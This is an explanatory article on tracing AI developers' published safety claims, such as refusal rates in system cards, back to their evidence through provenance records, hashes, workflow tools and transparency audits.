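# Provenance chains linking AI safety claims to the evidence behind them

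## What links a safety claim to its evidence?

A provenance chain is the set of linked records that leads from a published statement back to the tests, model, data and code that produced it. Computational scientists keep such chains for their results. AI developers make safety claims when they release a model, such as that it refuses dangerous requests, that its abilities fall below a danger threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. Readers usually get a number and a description of the test, but seldom the underlying records. Checking a claim involves three separate questions: whether the reader can trace it, whether the records behind it are genuine, and whether the evidence supports it.

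### Model cards and system cards

Most safety claims appear in a model card or a system card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, after researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The systems' documentation gave buyers little warning of this. The proposed card was a one- or two-page document to accompany any trained model, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The template has no place for logs of individual tests. Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data, and did not ask them to reveal proprietary techniques.

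A system card covers the whole product, including the safeguards around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, based on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet. Meta wrote 22 system cards for systems such as the Facebook and Instagram feeds. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish one with each major model. These cards have grown long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages. Companies use the names inconsistently. Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes as "simple, structured overviews". xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls itself a model card in its second sentence.

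The developer writes the model card and runs most of the tests. Anthropic, for example, says it ran the majority of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. Mitchell and colleagues expected the cards' readers to include engineers, purchasing organisations, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which is some evidence that users pay attention to them. Governments also rely on these documents. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had promised at an international summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, and had then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *AI System Disclosures* (2024), found that cards varied so much in breadth and depth that readers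 could not meaningfully compare them or tell whether a developer was obscuring something or did not know it.

### One claim, link by link

Suppose a system card includes the sentence "the released model refused 94% of 2,000 harmful prompts". That means 1,880 refusals and 120 other responses. This claim is invented, but developers publish many like it. For example, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for an earlier model. The following links connect the invented claim to its evidence.

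| Link | What a reader would need to find |
|---|---|
| Sentence | The dated version of the card, and what "released", "refused" and "harmful" mean |
| Aggregate score | The counts behind 94%, with any repeats, exclusions or averaging |
| Run record | Every prompt, answer and verdict from the test, with the settings |
| Prompt set | The exact file of 2,000 prompts and its version |
| Scoring rule and judge model | The written test for a refusal, and the model that applied it |
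| Harness | The version of the software that sent the prompts and scored the answers |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, random seed, answer length, attempts per prompt |
| System prompt and safeguards | The standing instructions and filters active during the test |
| Checkpoint | The saved version of the model's weights that answered |
| Training data and code | What the model learned from, and how |

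The link between a safety claim and its evidence starts with the claim's exact wording, because the same results can support different claims. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 83.1%, 10.9% and 5.9%. A developer could fairly report that the model refused 83% of harmful prompts, or that it failed to comply fully with 94% of them. Anthropic's measure for Opus 5 instead counts every response that did not facilitate the harm, including safe redirections. The wording of a claim can also change after publication, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) notes, so the claim's version needs to be recorded too.

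If the counts behind the aggregate score are missing, nobody can see what the developer left out. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) reports removing 1,901 of a planned 44,800 model answers because they failed for technical reasons. A developer who removed such answers without reporting it could shift a refusal rate if the failures clustered on one type of prompt. Mistakes also occur at this link. OpenAI revised the scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for HealthBench, a medical test, nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic corrected several charts that carried the wrong model's name in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

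The run record is the stored log of the test, and the damage from losing it is hard to repair. *AuditKIT* (2026) compared language models on 100 short texts but kept only the totals. The suitable statistical test for whether the differences were real compares models item by item, so it could no longer be run. In the invented case, nobody could read the 120 answers that were not refusals to find out whether they were harmless evasions or working instructions for a weapon. Keeping such a record is feasible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, stores the prompt, answer and score for each question and displays them in a public log viewer.

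A claim about "harmful prompts" means little unless it names the prompt set, because a model's results can vary widely between sets. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on several public sets. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the toxic prompts in one set, 12.44% in another and 0.22% in a third. Results can also change with the version of the evaluation. Anthropic notes that results for its older models differ from those in earlier system cards "due to routine evaluation updates", and OpenAI advises against comparing scores across its system cards because policies, graders and datasets change.

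Grading two thousand answers by hand is tedious, so developers commonly use another language model as the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges grade the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B. One found harmful compliance in 0.11% of cases and the other in 1.12%, about ten times as many. The judges agreed almost perfectly about needless refusals (a correlation of 0.990 across models) but poorly about harmful compliance (0.356), mostly because of partial answers that came with disclaimers. A claim about safety therefore depends more on the choice of judge than a claim about refusals does. Jeon and colleagues also found poor agreement among seven judges on some 563,000 answers, about 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores can also vary widely when rules replace the judge model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same set of answers scored from 54.59% to 90.37%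 under three rules for extracting the final answer from the text.

The harness applies these rules, and its defaults can matter as much as a developer's deliberate choices. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) documents a widely used harness whose strict rule rejected correct answers to arithmetic problems because the model had put a dollar sign before the number. Switching to the harness's looser rule raised accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566, with the model's output unchanged. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored other teams' published models with its own harness. The typical gap was only about two points, but one model with a published score of 57.9 on a coding test got 44.5. For agents, which act through tools over many steps, The Decoder reported that Epoch AI found that changing the controlling software alone can move a model's score by up to 15 percentage points.

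A language model's output is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. Larsen ran each prompt under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, changed verdict at least once. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts still flipped, some because of tiny differences in how the chips do arithmetic and some because the judge was inconsistent. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the 94% total would move much less than the individual verdicts, but someone trying to confirm a particular one of the 120 failures could easily fail to reproduce it. The software that loads and runs the model adds its own variation, which is why *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) treats a score as a property of the model, prompt, harness and computing environment together.

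A safety score also depends on the instructions and filters around the model. Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 96.34% of harmful requests with no system prompt, and to 98.54% with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer site. Neither figure includes the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production, so both may understate the safety of the product. Safeguards can also make it unclear which model a score describes. Claude Fable 5 redirects some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, one group of outside testers ended up with scores that mixed the two models, while another published two sets of scores, one counting the substitute's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure.

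The word "released" in the invented claim is accurate only if the tested checkpoint is the one that was released. Developers save many checkpoints during training, some without safeguards, and test several. If the claim isn't linked to a specific checkpoint, the 94% figure might come from a model that no customer ever used. Anthropic states that its Opus 5 results come from the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise. An exception is its tests of the cyber safeguards, which it ran on an earlier snapshot and considers representative. Readers can weigh that judgement only because Anthropic disclosed which snapshot it used.

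The training data and code are at the far end of the chain. If the 2,000 prompts, or close variants of them, were in the training data, the model may have learned to refuse those prompts and little else. OpenAI guards against this in one set of jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it did not use to generate training data, but outsiders have to take its word for this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for the EU AI Act, describes types and quantities of data, which is far too coarse to show whether a given prompt was included. Disclosure can also shrink over time. NTIA observed that Meta broke down the data for its first LLaMA model by source but described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix of public material.

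### Hashes and digital signatures

Naming each link is not enough if the file behind a name can change, so the record also needs the file's hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from its contents. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in one of the 2,000 prompts gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files that share a SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore print the hash of its prompt file in the system card and keep the prompts secret. If an auditor later receives the file in confidence, she can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The method works equally well for weights, code and run records. A hash can't establish who made a file or whether its contents are true, since a fabricated log can be hashed like any other file.

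A digital signature also shows who signed a file. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. A program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the signer, but cannot forge a new one. People can also sign a statement about files, such as that a certain harness produced a certain run record from a certain checkpoint, which software engineers call an attestation. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend recording hashes or signatures at several points in a dataset's history to make tampering detectable. The key's owner can still sign a false statement, or run the test ten times and sign only the best result. Public transparency logs, whose entries nobody can quietly remove, partly address this problem.

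### Traceable, authentic, reproducible, valid

A safety claim is traceable if a reader can get from it to the evidence. The record of a test is authentic if it is what the test produced, unaltered. The test is reproducible if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it supports the claim.

If the invented system card links to a complete log with 1,880 rows marked as refusals, but an employee changed 60 of the verdicts before uploading it, the claim is traceable to a record that is not authentic. A claim can also be untraceable when the record behind it is authentic. For example, the company's server may hold an untouched, signed log of the run that produced the 94%, but the log is one of a dozen from that month and nothing in the card shows which one it is.

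Reproducibility is separate from both. If the model's weights and the prompts are public, an outsider can rerun the test and get 94% without seeing the developer's log. Outsiders often can't rerun tests of closed models, even if the developer kept a log. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal testing software, large amounts of computing power or settings that the public service does not offer. When the Norwegian institute published its review, Anthropic had shut both models down because of a US export-control order, so for a time no customer could have rerun any test, and a good log would have been the only evidence left to inspect.

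A claim can have all of this and still mislead, because refusal is a poor measure of safety. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of needless refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful compliance (−0.032). One model, Airavata-7B, refused 40.70% of benign prompts in one test set and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety questions, also treats refusal frequency as a description of behaviour that cannot measure safety by itself. A low compliance rate can mislead too. Larsen recorded the lowest rate, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, and suspects that the models were producing text too incoherent to help anyone.

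## How does computational science record where a result came from?

Like a number in a system card, a number in a computational science paper may depend on dozens of files, settings and programs, only a few of which the paper names. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common vocabulary for recording the rest. Several kinds of software now write such records automatically.

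### The PROV model

PROV describes the history of a thing as a graph with three kinds of node. In W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), an entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing "with some fixed aspects". An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Because an entity's aspects are fixed, an object that changes can be recorded as more than one entity. In W3C's example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge. The car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can be two entities, so that the drive used one and generated the other. A model before and after a round of safety training is likewise two entities, even if the company sells both under one name.

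Four relations connect most of the nodes. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, one entity *was derived from* another, and an activity *was associated with* an agent. The last relation can also name a plan, meaning the steps that the agent intended to follow. In a slightly simplified form of W3C's notation, the invented claim that a model refused 94% of 2,000 harmful prompts might look like this:

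```
used(test, checkpoint-7)
used(test, prompts-v3)
used(test, system-prompt)
wasGeneratedBy(answers, test)
wasAssociatedWith(test, safety-team, harness-v2)

used(grading, answers)
used(grading, judge-model)
used(grading, refusal-rule)
wasGeneratedBy(verdicts, grading)

wasDerivedFrom(score-94, verdicts)
wasDerivedFrom(card-sentence, score-94)
```

Here "test" and "grading" are activities, "safety-team" is an agent, and everything else is an entity, including the harness, which serves as the plan. A reader starts at the bottom and works up. The sentence in the card came from the score, which came from the verdicts. The grading step produced the verdicts by applying a judge model and a rule to the answers, which came from checkpoint 7. A full record would add the times, the temperature and a hash for each file.

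Such a graph can still leave out a lot. W3C warns that if an activity used one thing and generated another, the second did not necessarily derive from the first, since a painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas. In the invented test, the harness could load all 2,000 prompts and skip 50 of them after errors, and the line "used(test, prompts-v3)" would still be true. PROV has no rule for when a derivation exists, so whoever writes the record decides, and can just as easily write a false line. W3C's partial remedy is the bundle, a named set of statements that is itself an entity, so people can also record who wrote the provenance and when. A developer's safety team and an outside auditor could each publish a bundle about the same test, and readers could compare them.

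Even a true and complete graph records what influenced a result, which is different from what supports it. This distinction is central to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Similarly, the last line of the graph shows where the card's sentence came from, but not whether a 94% refusal rate is a good reason to call the model safe.

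### Three ways to capture it

Few people would record provenance by hand for every analysis, but a workflow system can do it automatically because it runs the analysis itself. The scientist describes the work as a series of steps, each with a tool, inputs and outputs. The system starts each step when its inputs are ready, passes the files along and logs what it did. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) separates the plan (prospective provenance) from the record of what happened (retrospective provenance), which includes details such as the parameter values, the tools that ran, how long they took and whether they succeeded. A reader who has both can check whether the scientists ran the analysis they had planned. Biologists who don't write code can use Galaxy, a web-based workflow system with more than 7,500 tools.

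The record covers only what passes through the system, and some systems leave a lot unrecorded. Leo and colleagues describe COMPSs, a supercomputing system that works out its steps while it runs, so no separate plan exists beforehand. Autosubmit, which climate researchers use, doesn't track inputs and outputs, so its users have to supply that information themselves.

Many scientists never use a workflow system and simply write a script, so other tools record what the script does as it runs. One of these, noWorkflow, works on unmodified Python scripts, which the scientist launches with noWorkflow's own command. The tool first analyses the code and then uses Python's built-in profiling functions to trace which function calls which. According to *Facilitating the sharing of electrophysiology data analysis results through in-depth provenance capture* (2023), its main purpose is to store repeated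 runs and highlight the differences between them. Such a history could reveal that a developer had reported only its best run. The drawback is that noWorkflow keeps its records in its own database format. *YesWorkflow* (2015) introduced a complementary tool that works out a script's planned steps and data flow from simple annotations added by the scientist.

ReproZip tracks the calls that a program must make to the operating system whenever it opens a file or starts another program. These calls let it capture the data, software libraries and settings that an experiment depended on, as Chirigati, Shasha and Freire describe in *ReproZip*. It monitors the calls with ptrace, a Linux facility for monitoring other programs, according to VIDA-NYU's *Linux tool enabling reproducible experiments (packer)*. ReproZip then packs everything into one file, which a reviewer can unpack and run on a compatible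 computer or in a virtual machine. This suits an experiment run on one machine. If a script sends its prompts to a model on a company's server, the calls show that the script opened a network connection, but not which model weights produced the response.

The third approach is to package a result together with its history. An RO-Crate is a folder of research files with one metadata file that describes them and how they relate. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) describes a plan for crates to hold both a workflow and a particular execution of it, and Leo and colleagues turned that plan into Workflow Run RO-Crate. This format has three levels of detail. The simplest describes one or more programs, even if a person started them by hand. The next adds the workflow as a whole, and the most detailed adds every step inside it. Leo and colleagues also mapped the format to PROV, so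 a crate's inputs correspond to "used" and its outputs to "was generated by".

Leo and colleagues tested the crate format on a workflow that finds tumours in prostate images with deep-learning models. Two different workflow systems ran the same analysis and produced nearly identical crates, and a toolkit then reran both computations automatically from the crates alone. For the rerun to work, the crates had to store the original file names, because both systems had renamed the files to their hashes to avoid clashes and the image format needs companion files with matching names. Leo and colleagues conclude that the crate format can support reproducibility but not ensure it, because much depends on the workflow language and on whether the scientist also packaged the software environment. On a checklist of 20 kinds of provenance information, the crates covered nine fully and four partly, while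 records in an earlier format, CWLProv, covered three fully and five partly.

A crate can point to a large or confidential file instead of containing it, and access to that file can be restricted to authorised people. An extension called Five Safes RO-Crate is designed for the secure environments that hold British health data. A researcher submits a request that names a pre-approved workflow. After checks that include validation, sign-off and a review of the output for confidential information, the final crate is safe to publish. A secret set of harmful prompts could go through a similar procedure. Leo and colleagues also describe a way to link records from several organisations, such as the hospital that took a tissue sample and the laboratory that trained a model on its image. A developer and an outside tester could link their records in the same way.

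### Versions for machine learning and AI agents

General provenance formats did not suit machine learning well. *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (2019) proposed extending PROV because W3C's existing machine learning vocabulary did not separate training, validation and testing. A record that separates these stages can help show whether any test prompts were also in the training data.

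Most machine-learning engineers use experiment trackers such as MLflow, which log settings and scores. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *yProv4ML*, object that these tools use proprietary formats and do little to track lineage. Their library's commands are modelled on MLflow's. An engineer adds one line to start a run, one to end it and a few in between to choose what is logged. The library stores artefacts such as checkpoints and source code, parameters such as the learning rate, and metrics that change during training, such as error and power use. It automatically adds some information about the software environment and writes the result as a PROV file. When training runs on many processors, each process writes its own file and a further record links them. In work with Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, Padovani and colleagues used the library on more than 500 graphics processors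 (GPUs) at once, though frontier developers train on far more. A bigger limitation for safety claims is that the engineer chooses most of what the library logs. If nobody logs a checkpoint or a poor score, the file will still look complete.

Records of AI agents need more detail because the agents' steps depend on a model's answers. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with types for the agent, each tool it runs, each call to a model, the prompt and the response. Once a programmer adds one line above each tool's code and wraps the connection to the model, the system stores every prompt and response with the model's name, provider and temperature, and links them to the tasks before and after.

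Souza and colleagues tried this on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effect of several control options, a scoring routine rates them, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice affects the next, so one bad decision can spoil every layer above it. Someone who notices an odd choice at layer 2 can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace the inputs back to the sensors, and list the later decisions it influenced. Souza and colleagues, who call the evaluation preliminary, showed that the record can be used to trace decisions this way but did not measure how many errors people found with it.

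Newer tools try to tie individual claims to evidence. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) presents a research workbench that exports a whole session with an AI as a package that another researcher can import and inspect. It acknowledges that rerunning the work still depends on whether the package retains the inputs and the conditions under which the software ran. PROV was meant to end the confusion of formats, but it has not done so. Thirteen years later, *ProvCards* (2026) still lists incompatible recording mechanisms among the main obstacles, along with provenance that stays embedded in one system's records. Wang and colleagues also found that few of the systems they surveyed had any reported protection against someone altering the record afterwards, a weakness that matters for authenticity.

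### How often a published record works

The best evidence on what sharing a record achieves comes from Jupyter notebooks, which hold code, explanatory notes and the code's output in one file. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, searched a large archive of biomedical papers for links to notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found notebooks in 2,660 repositories (project folders), then tried to rerun the Python ones automatically and compare the new output with the output stored in each file.

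| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---:|
| Found through the papers | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Selected for a rerun | 15,817 |
| Required software installed | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Of the notebooks the researchers tried to rerun, 7.6% finished and 5.6% gave identical results. For about a third, the software would not install. Among the rest, the most common problem was a software module that was missing or would not load, which stopped 6,588 notebooks. Another 1,249 failed because the author had left the data out of the repository or had written a file path that worked only on their own computer.

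The figures measure how often a published record works without help, so they don't show that 94% of the results were wrong. The test was harsh because Samuel and Mietchen repaired nothing by hand, although many faults were easy to fix, and ignored packaged software environments even where authors had provided them. Notebooks are also weaker than the provenance systems above, since authors don't have to record which version of each library the code used.

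That omission seems to have mattered a great deal. Of the 324 notebooks that finished but gave different results, only one had a standard file listing its required software, compared with at least 353 of the 879 with identical results. Samuel and Mietchen considered other causes, such as random numbers, changing data, and code that the author had run out of order, but saw no reason why these should correlate so closely with the presence of a file. Careful authors may do several things right at once, so the correlation doesn't prove that the file made the difference, but it is good evidence that an easily made record of software versions helps.

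Records can also disappear or stop working over time. Samuel and Mietchen had run the same study in 2021, with similar success rates. All 49 repositories that were missing then were still missing in 2023, when the total had reached 122. They also had to repair their own code before rerunning it, partly because the software it relied on had changed. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites an earlier study of notebooks on GitHub in which 24.11% were reproducible but only 4.03% gave the original results.

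Readers can use a working record to find mistakes, even in a reproducible result. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper whose published notebook let other researchers repeat the analysis, which led to the paper's retraction.

There is little evidence on how many scientists use provenance tools. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, call provenance underused in machine learning and blame the extra work, the volume of data and benefits that developers don't see immediately. This is plausible, but they give no count. Leo and colleagues report that six workflow systems could write their crates, while only one program supported CWLProv, perhaps because it was hard to implement. Those numbers describe what software can do, but scientists may leave the feature switched off. Samuel and Mietchen counted use of the simplest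 precaution, a standard file listing the required software, and found it in 1,169 of the 2,660 repositories they studied, or 44%.

### Where frontier AI differs

Scientific provenance systems work best when researchers can share the inputs and rerun the code, the software stays the same, and the result doesn't depend on someone's judgement. Science often doesn't meet these conditions, and safety tests of frontier models, the most capable ones, meet none of the four.

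Samuel and Mietchen could attempt thousands of reruns because the code was public. Developers of closed frontier models withhold the weights and often the prompts for commercial and security reasons. The health-data crates suggest a partial solution, in which the public record names the confidential files and outsiders rely on someone with access to check them.

Code is harder to rerun once it includes a model. Scientists often preserve a program in a container, which packages it with its software environment. But a container does not identify the weights, training data, random seed or hardware, and cannot guarantee bit-for-bit identical arithmetic on AI chips (Alnasir, 2026, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*). That review is about scientific workflows, but AI safety tests depend on the same things. Repeating the training is harder still. Even restarting it exactly from a partway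 point may require the weights, the order of the training data, the state of the random-number generator and the internal state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Very few outsiders could afford to repeat a frontier training run, so in practice any check has to start from a saved checkpoint.

Scientists can slow the decay of their software by keeping old versions of each library, but a tester who reaches a model over the internet can't keep an old version of the model. PROV-AGENT stores the model's name and provider, but the provider can change the weights or filters behind that name, and the tester's log would look the same. The judge model may also run on another company's server and change in the same way.

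Human judgement is the hardest of these to record. People decide what counts as a refusal, which of several runs goes into the system card and whether a result is below a danger threshold. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) observes that scientific workflow systems also rarely record in a structured form why someone chose a configuration. In its seven-month audit of a laboratory notebook shared by people and AI agents, only one study recorded why one curve fit was accepted over the others, and it did so in free text.

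Alnasir recommends storing, for each decision a model makes, the model's version, its exact input, any measure of confidence, the rule or threshold that applied and the action that followed. A judge model's verdict on each of the 2,000 answers would fit this scheme well. The scheme fits less well when an expert reads a conversation about pathogens and decides that the model gave no meaningful help. The record can include who the expert was, what she read and what she concluded, but it will include her reasons only if someone asked her to write them down.

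## How far can claims in published model and system cards be traced?

System cards rarely include the records behind their claims. Researchers have tried to measure how much is missing, some by scoring whole companies and others by checking individual results or claims.

### What companies disclose

Since 2023, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has scored large AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency in 15 areas, such as how a company acquires training data, who can access its model and how it monitors use after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Five leading frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that such companies avoid the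 embarrassment of a low score but "lack incentives to be highly transparent".

The fall in the average may overstate the decline, because the researchers also made the test harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that they added indicators, tightened others and scored four companies for the first time. The rankings are better evidence of change. Among the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes these shifts to real changes in the companies' practices. For instance, Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model.

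A company's score is a poor guide to whether anyone can trace its claims, because the index measures which kinds of information the company discloses. A company could describe its safety tests well without linking any result to a log. The scores are also becoming outdated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced several times.

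### Missing test settings

To trace a claim, a reader needs details of the particular test behind it, and these are scarce. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for them in *Evaluation Cards*, using a database of about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations. The results cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests), and come from leaderboards, evaluation software and direct contributions. The database files each score under a path that runs from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric.

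The audit measured reproducibility for each combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric, such as GPT-5's accuracy on a set of maths problems. For an ordinary test, the record must include the temperature and the maximum answer length. For a test of an agent, it must also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. A combination fails if any required field is empty. Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) failed. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent test had an evaluation plan or limits on record.

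This is a lenient standard. A result can pass without a random seed, a description of the hardware or anything that identifies the checkpoint, so the 3.5% that passed aren't necessarily traceable. Some results may have failed only because the database is incomplete. The measure checks whether the database has an entry for the setting, so a temperature that a developer reported in a footnote counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database.

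Developers' results came with less detail about test settings than outside parties' results did. Reuel and colleagues compared the two for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark where the database had results from both. On average, outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and developers' records contained 0.0%. An average this low may partly reflect how the developers' results reached the database, perhaps as bare scores copied from announcements. Even so, it fits a pattern in which developers publish scores without the test conditions.

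Another of the audit's headline figures, a median documentation score of 10.7%, should be read with more caution. Each benchmark's score is the average of its marks, from 0 to 1, on 28 fields, including its goals, scoring method and known limitations. A score of 10.7% is equivalent to full marks on three fields and zero on the other 25. But many of the fields depend on benchmark descriptions generated by a separate program, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, the 64 with such a description scored 93%, while the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore seems to reflect the program's limited coverage more than any failure by the benchmarks' creators to document their work.

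### Second opinions

If several organisations run the same test and agree, readers have some reason to trust the result even without the records. This seldom happens, and of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party.

Outside organisations usually supply the results. For GPT-5, they supplied 186 of the 213. Developers were the only source in 15.1% of cases on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety percentage is less reassuring than it looks because it covers benchmarks that outsiders can run. Some of the most prominent safety figures in system cards come from a developer's private prompts, so nobody else can report results on them.

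Reuel and colleagues compared scores that different organisations had reported for the same model, benchmark and metric. They divided the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the length of the metric's scale and flagged any gap above 5%, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 181 groups of results they could compare this way, 94 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold. They also give a figure of 7.2%, which is a share of all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, apparently including many whose scores were not comparable. Neither figure is a good estimate for published results in general, since few models have been tested by several organisations. The threshold also ignores random variation, which alone could produce a five-point gap on a small benchmark.

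Organisations sometimes report very different scores under the same model name. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, ranges from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one. To explain either gap, a reader would need the exact model and settings, which most records lack.

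EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* explains that each score on the audit's public website links to the paper, model card or blog post that published it, with a line reference, so readers can reliably trace a score to its published source. The project also shows gaps instead of estimating missing values. But if the original document doesn't link to a run record, readers can't trace the score any further.

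### How well model cards support their claims

Many safety claims have no score attached, so an audit of benchmark results can't cover them. In *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload a model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many models. Mahule used a three-point scale aligned with the policies of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes AI principles.

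| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims had the weakest support of the three kinds, but the study's abstract doesn't define the grades, so "well-supported" could mean anything from a citation to a full set of logs. A single grade for verifiability may also mix traceability with validity.

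Mahule repeatedly resampled the data and estimated that 33.5% to 42.8% of claims overall are well supported. Treating the 412 claims as independent would give almost exactly the same range. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and a careful author probably supports most of the claims in a card, so the real uncertainty is likely larger.

The sample also doesn't represent frontier system cards. Hugging Face cards mostly describe models that anyone can download, and their authors range from large companies to students. HELM's reports come from an outside tester, whereas a system card comes from the company selling the model. Claims in frontier system cards could therefore be easier or harder to trace than those in the sample. Frontier developers describe far more tests than a typical Hugging Face author does, but outsiders can more easily rerun tests on a downloadable model.

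### Tracing a refusal rate

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The card runs to more than 200 pages and is detailed by industry standards, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain gaps in it.

One of its main safety figures is a harmless response rate of 94.67% (± 0.73%). Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests with no system prompt and counted the answers that didn't help with the harm. The table below traces this figure through the ten links of a provenance chain, using the passage that reports the test and the card's general notes on its evaluations.

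| Link | Status | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Stated | The card's date and a definition of a harmless response |
| Aggregate score | Partly stated | A percentage and a margin, but no counts or exclusions |
| Run record | Absent | A short description of one failure |
| Prompt set | Partly stated | 16 policy areas and seven languages, but no total, version or hash |
| Scoring rule and judge model | Partly stated | The definition and a note that grading was strict, but no named judge |
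| Harness | Absent | Nothing |
| Sampling settings | Partly stated | Extended reasoning switched on, but no temperature or number of attempts |
| System prompt and safeguards | Stated | No system prompt and none of the extra safeguards used in production |
| Checkpoint | Partly stated | The "final snapshot", with no identifier or hash |
| Training data and code | Partly stated | Broad types of data and a cut-off date, but no code |

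Two links are fully stated, six partly stated and two absent. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier card for Claude Opus 5 for more on the method, and calls the two methods "largely similar". The earlier card may fill some of the gaps, but readers can't be sure which of its details still apply.

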